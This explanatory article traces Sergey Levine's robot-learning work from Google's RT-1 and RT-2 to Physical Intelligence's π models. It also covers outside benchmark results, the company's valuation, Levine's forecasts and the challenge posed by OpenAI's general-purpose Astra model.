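RT-1 uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It receives the instruction and the last six camera images, and chooses an action three times a second. Each action has eleven numbers: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the wheeled base, and one to switch between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. RT-1 divides each movement's range into 256 equal slices and picks one, much as a language model picks the next word from its vocabulary.

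RT-1 succeeded on 97% of familiar instructions, against 72% for the best older design trained on the same data. The paper's summary gives this rate for "over 700" instructions, but the test covered only a little over 200. On 21 new instructions, which combined verbs and objects it had been trained on in other instructions, RT-1 succeeded 76% of the time, against 52% for the best alternative. It couldn't produce a completely new motion, and its success rate fell to 59% with unfamiliar backgrounds.

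Variety in the data mattered more than quantity. When Brohan and colleagues removed a quarter of the tasks but kept 97% of the demonstrations, the average score in tests under new conditions fell from 73% to 54%. Halving the demonstrations while keeping every task lowered it about as much, to 50%.

The researchers also added 209,000 successful grasps from QT-Opt, made by a different type of arm, to the training data. RT-1's success rate at picking objects from a bin rose from 22% to 39%, while its score on its usual tasks fell by only two points. When trained only on the other arm's grasps, it never succeeded. So experience from one robot could help another, as long as the model was also trained on data from the robot it controlled.

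Levine is one of about fifty authors. The contribution statement credits him with managing or advising the project and helping to write the paper, but not with network design, data collection or experiments. Vuong worked on the network and the experiments.

### Robot actions as text

RT-1 had 35 million parameters and contained little information about the world beyond the kitchens in its training data. In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, which had billions of parameters. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how Google built RT-2 from PaLM-E, an existing language model that could also interpret images. PaLM-E had written commands in English, which a smaller model turned into movements. The RT-2 team dropped the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to output the movements directly.

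Language models read and write text in small units called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or numbers. RT-2 writes an arm movement as a string of numbers. Lee gives the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217":

| Number | What it controls |
|---|---|
| 1 | whether to continue or stop |
| 128, 91, 241 | position of the gripper in three directions |
| 5, 101, 127 | rotation of the gripper around three axes |
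| 217 | how far the gripper opens |

If one direction had a range from −10 to 10 cm (an invented range), each of 256 slices would be about 0.8 mm wide, and 91 would mean roughly −2.9 cm.

The robot sends RT-2 a camera image with a question such as "What action should the robot take to move coke can to Taylor Swift?" The model outputs a string of numbers, the arm moves a few inches, and the robot sends a new image. A task can take dozens of rounds. RT-2 was too large to run on the robot, so it ran in a Google data centre and sent its commands over the network.

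Google called this a vision-language-action model (VLA), and the name stuck. The same network produces both words and movements. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023), a survey, describes RT-2 as learning from both web and robot data. In the Taylor Swift test, the robot moved the can to her photograph and not to those of Snoop Dogg or Tom Cruise, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. Hausman, who was on the team, recalled that this was "the moment where it clicked for us". The model had learned to recognize her from web data, and it had learned how to push a can from RT-1's demonstrations.

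Google reported that RT-2 succeeded in 62% of tests in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for RT-1. The two did about equally well on familiar tasks. Levine, Hausman, Ichter and Vuong are among the RT-2 paper's several dozen authors. Hausman was later one of five roboticists who left Google to co-found Physical Intelligence.

### Pooling data from many robots

The experiment with QT-Opt's grasps combined data from two types of robot. Later in 2023, Open X-Embodiment extended the idea to 60 datasets and 22 types of robot, according to the review *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023). The data came from 21 institutions and included more than a million episodes, or recorded attempts at a task.

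At laboratories with little data of their own, a version of RT-1 trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratories' own methods. At laboratories that already had plenty of data, RT-1's small network did not benefit from the other laboratories' data, but the much larger RT-2 did. Levine was one of well over a hundred authors, so it is hard to tell from the author list how much he contributed.

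In 2024 researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and elsewhere used large parts of this collection to train Octo and OpenVLA, two models that anyone can download. OpenVLA follows RT-2's approach and has 7 billion parameters, while Octo is far smaller. Levine co-authored both.

Google still develops VLAs. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced the latest in November, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that it succeeds 52% of the time at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, a task its predecessor always failed. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot running it alongside a second model sorted car parts with 96% success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, but Google did not disclose the number of attempts.

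## Why did Levine co-found Physical Intelligence, and what has it shown so far?

In February 2024, Levine and six others founded Physical Intelligence in San Francisco. Hausman, Ichter and Vuong came from Google DeepMind, and Finn was at Stanford. The other two were Adnan Esmail, from the defence technology company Anduril, and Lachy Groom, an entrepreneur and former executive at the payments company Stripe. Hausman is the chief executive, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). Levine kept his professorship at Berkeley.

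In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine explained why he co-founded Physical Intelligence. He said the work at Google had been excellent, but Google had treated it as fundamental research. In his view, a robot foundation model also takes an industrial effort, "more like the Apollo program than it is a science experiment". That effort requires putting robots where people need them, collecting data there on a large scale, and caring more about the model than about publishing papers.

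Physical Intelligence gives a second reason in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Robotic surgery, construction and warehouse automation each need an entire company. If each of those companies also has to work out from scratch how a robot should perceive and move, few will succeed. Physical Intelligence wants to supply that ability to all of them.

### How π0 produces a motion

The company introduced its first model, π0 ("pi-zero"), in October 2024. Like RT-2, it is a vision-language-action model, and it is built on a model from Google's open Gemma family. RT-2 outputs commands as strings of numbers, at most a few strings per second, which is too coarse and slow for folding a shirt. π0 adds a part called the action expert, which outputs continuous motor commands. Levine compared this part to a small motor cortex.

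The action expert uses *flow matching*, a technique that turns random noise into a motion in several small steps. Training works like this:

1. Take a short recorded stretch of motor commands, *a*, and an equally long list of random numbers, *ε*.
2. Mix them: x = (1 − t)ε + ta, where *t* is a random number between 0 and 1. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded motion.
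3. Give the network the mixture, *t*, the camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. Train it to output a − ε, the direction from the noise to the motion.

To act, the robot starts with fresh random numbers, uses the network to compute which way to adjust them, adjusts them slightly and repeats. After about ten rounds, the numbers describe a smooth stretch of motion for the robot to carry out.

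If half of the demonstrators reached around a cup 10 cm to the right (+10) and half 10 cm to the left (−10), a network trained to predict the average would output 0 and hit the cup. In guided policy search, Levine had avoided this problem by making the teaching controllers agree on one side. Flow matching can keep both options. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 5 cm and the mixture of noise and action is at +4 halfway through, it either started at −2 and is heading for +10, or started at +18 and is heading for −10. The first is about 600 times more likely, so the network outputs a direction of about +12. Following that direction for the remaining half leads to 4 + ½ × 12 = 10, to the right of the cup. Different starting noise could have led the arm to the left.

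Physical Intelligence trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. In the company's own tests, π0 did much better than Octo and OpenVLA, the two open models Levine had co-authored, at tasks such as folding shirts and clearing tables.

### New homes, practice and unfamiliar arms

The next model, π0.5, came out in April 2025 and was designed to work in homes that were not in its training data. The company collected data with mobile robots in about 100 homes, combined it with data from other robots and the web, and tested the model in new kitchens and bedrooms. Given an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen", π0.5 first generates the next step as text, such as "pick up the plate", and the action expert then produces the motion.

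This made the robots easier to teach. Levine told Patel that people at first steered them by remote control. Once the model was good enough, people could improve it by standing next to the robot and telling it what to do next, because the model could already produce the motions and mostly had to learn which one to use.

Levine also described behaviour that nobody had deliberately taught. A laundry robot accidentally picked up two T-shirts and threw the second one, which was in its way, back into the bin. When the researchers dropped other things on the table, it put those back too. He thinks a model trained on enough different behaviours starts to combine them in new ways. These are anecdotes, and he conceded that someone may have recorded a similar motion before.

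Both models learned by imitation, although Levine had argued in lectures that reinforcement learning is often better for robots. He told Patel that a robot that knows nothing takes far too long to learn from experience, so the company was using imitation to build up knowledge first. Two months later, in November 2025, the company presented π*0.6, which learns from its own attempts.

For π*0.6, a second network estimates how much longer the job will take from any given moment. If it predicts 60 more seconds, and five seconds later predicts only 40, the actions in between were better than expected, and the training program labels them good. If the prediction has risen to 70, the program labels them bad. When a person takes over to correct the robot, the program labels the person's actions good. The policy then trains on all the actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working,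 the label is always set to "good".

This design largely avoids the problem of inflated estimates that conservative Q-learning addressed, because the policy only imitates actions that a robot or a person took and never searches for the action with the highest estimate.

Physical Intelligence reported that this training more than doubled the jobs completed per hour on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

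In April 2026 the company introduced π0.7, a model that accepts instructions about how to do a task as well as what to do. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, it folded clothes with two UR5e arms, a common industrial type, after learning to fold only on much smaller, cheaper arms. It had used UR5e arms for other jobs but had no demonstrations of folding with them.

### What outsiders have measured

All of those results come from the company's own tests. RoboLab, a benchmark run by Nvidia, offers an outside comparison on 120 simulated tasks, each with a written instruction. The table shows success rates for three Physical Intelligence models, the best specialised robot model on the leaderboard (Lakeside) and the best system of any kind (AMP1), in which a language model acts as an agent. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens.

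| Model | All tasks | Simple | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 15.5% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 2.9% |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 29.7% | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Lakeside | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% |
| AMP1 | 86.0% | 86.8% | 87.7% | 79.1% |

The company made a lot of progress between π0 and π0.5, but π0.5 still failed most of the time, and several newer robot models have overtaken it. The leaderboard doesn't include π*0.6 or π0.7, so it doesn't show how good the company's current models are. Simulated results can also mislead, although Nvidia reports that the simulated ranking closely matches that of RoboArena, a benchmark with real robots.

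### Customers and money

On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of its API, which lets other companies use its models. A developer uploads recordings from its own robot, adapts a model to them on Physical Intelligence's computers and then runs the model over the internet. In one example from Physical Intelligence, a wheel loader in Utah fills a dump truck in a commercial deployment with nobody in the cab. In another, which took four days of work with the API, a two-armed robot from the company Almond smooths the edges of parts for building robots like itself. Physical Intelligence gave no success rates for the examples, and some users had trouble with their network connections.

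Investors valued Physical Intelligence at about $2.4 billion in 2024, $5.6 billion in 2025 and $11.5 billion earlier in 2026. By late October it was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, but people familiar with the matter said it had no revenue yet, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). Skild AI, a competitor that investors valued at $14 billion in January, said in September that its annualised revenue had passed $100 million.

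### Levine's forecasts

Levine described to Patel a household robot that would take one long instruction, to make dinner at six, do laundry on Saturdays and discuss the shopping each week, and then work for six months or a year. Asked when this would be possible, Levine first said "single-digit years" and, when pressed, agreed that five years was a good median, which would be 2030.

He was more interested in when a "flywheel" would start. Robots useful enough for real work collect experience, the experience makes them better, and better robots get more kinds of work. Levine hoped the first such robots would be deployed within one or two years. The commercial deployments of October 2026 arguably meet that target. But people still do much of the work of improving these robots, including collecting demonstrations, training the model, watching it fail and deciding what to record next.

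Patel objected that self-driving cars had also looked close in 2009 and then took more than a decade. Levine had three answers:

- Computer vision in 2009 could produce a good demo but broke down in new places, and today's systems generalise much better.
- A robot can often correct its mistakes and learn from them. A badly folded T-shirt does no harm, while a driving error can kill someone.
- Language models now supply some common sense, such as what might happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign.

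These are good reasons to expect a faster start, but they are less informative about the last step, building a robot that needs no supervision. Levine acknowledged that nobody knows how much data that step will take. He estimated that the company's robot data was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train models on images and text.

Cheaper hardware would help, because more robots collect more data. The PR2 that Levine used in 2014 cost $400,000, though that paid for a complete robot with two arms and a wheeled base. The price of an arm alone fell tenfold, from $30,000 when he started his Berkeley lab to about $3,000 at Physical Intelligence. Levine credits larger production runs, better motors and joints, and AI. AI makes cheaper arms usable because a robot that can see what it is doing can correct for an inexact arm, while a factory robot that repeats a motion blindly has to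 be extremely precise.

### Jobs and risks

Patel suggested that a robot able to run a house could also do most blue-collar work. Levine wouldn't estimate what share of physical work robots might take over. He expects them to spread much like AI coding tools, starting with a narrow set of tasks under a person's supervision, with the two together doing better than either alone. Asked whether society should plan for full automation, he called that "a very reasonable way to look at things", but warned that technology rarely develops as people expect and that the transition matters as much as the end state. He mainly recommended more schooling: "Education is the best buffer somebody has against the negative effects of change." Patel pointed out that AI may automate educated work first. Levine replied that education is valuable more for the ability to learn new skills than for the facts themselves.

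In this interview, Levine used "safety" to mean that robots work reliably, recognise unusual situations and recover from errors. He said that some physical tasks are safety-critical. Patel brought up an "intelligence explosion" and asked how far robots could speed up the construction of data centres and factories. Levine answered that in principle they could help "quite a lot", but he didn't discuss whether advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. When Patel asked whether China's lead in manufacturing would be decisive, Levine called for the United States to invest in robot hardware as well as AI.

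### Does a robot need its own model?

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that turned out to be able to control robots directly. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and that its fifth painting was remarkably good. Astra also briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a robot benchmark, ahead of π0.5.

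According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra succeeded 57.1% of the time on RoboLab with the standard budget and 69.2% with ten times as much. π0.5 succeeded 28.0% of the time. 宋 (2026) reports in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* that Nvidia's researchers got 74.8% by running Astra inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 66.3% when the model produced the actions directly.

However, the set-up matters a great deal. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an experiment by Espinola and colleagues in which six leading models could make only one gripper movement per turn and had no ready-made skills. They completed between 0% and 44% of the episodes in a simulated test called LIBERO-10, and Astra did best.

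Speed is the more serious limit. Astra stops for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, while Patel put the reaction time of Physical Intelligence's model at about a tenth of a second. A simulation can be paused while Astra thinks, but a real robot that waited that long couldn't catch a falling cup. Astra is also far too large to run on a robot. The Princeton doctoral student Zeyu Shen told Williams that for such reasons it won't "just take over everything" in robotics. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually handle both the reasoning and the movements.

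OpenAI has taken Zhang's side of the argument. In November 2026 it disbanded its separate robotics team (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). The researchers joined the main research group, and the hardware and applied teams moved to the division that builds products. OpenAI said this would speed up its robotics work, and it still plans to show a humanoid robot in 2027. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build on the video model Sora, but then they saw what the general models could do. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the move as a sign that OpenAI considers robotics "no longer a special problem". Money may also have played a part, as OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter and has been cutting side projects.

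If OpenAI is right, Physical Intelligence could lose much of its technical advantage to one of its 2024 investors. A commentator quoted in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026) has already concluded that the "OpenAI of robotics" will be OpenAI itself, not Physical Intelligence or Skild. The investors negotiating at $20 billion evidently disagreed, since those talks took place almost two months after Astra's release.

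The strongest argument for the specialists is probably their data. In *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, O'Shei (2026) reports that Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, pointed out that companies working on factory floors collect information about each site that general datasets can't reproduce. Physical Intelligence's API is a way to get robots into many such places. O'Shei's other objection, that a model in a distant data centre responds too slowly and depends on the connection, also applies to Physical Intelligence, because most of its API users run their robots over the internet.

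Levine had considered the question a year earlier, when Patel asked whether the best model for office work would also control robots. He said he hoped so, but he expected robotics to help the model too. A model that has to get things done in the physical world learns which details matter, and that might make it better at everything else. He also guessed that cheap robots would do some of their computing remotely and fall back on a "dumber reactive mode" when the connection was poor. In such a robot, a model like Astra could plan, while a small, fast model like π0.5 would still move the arm.
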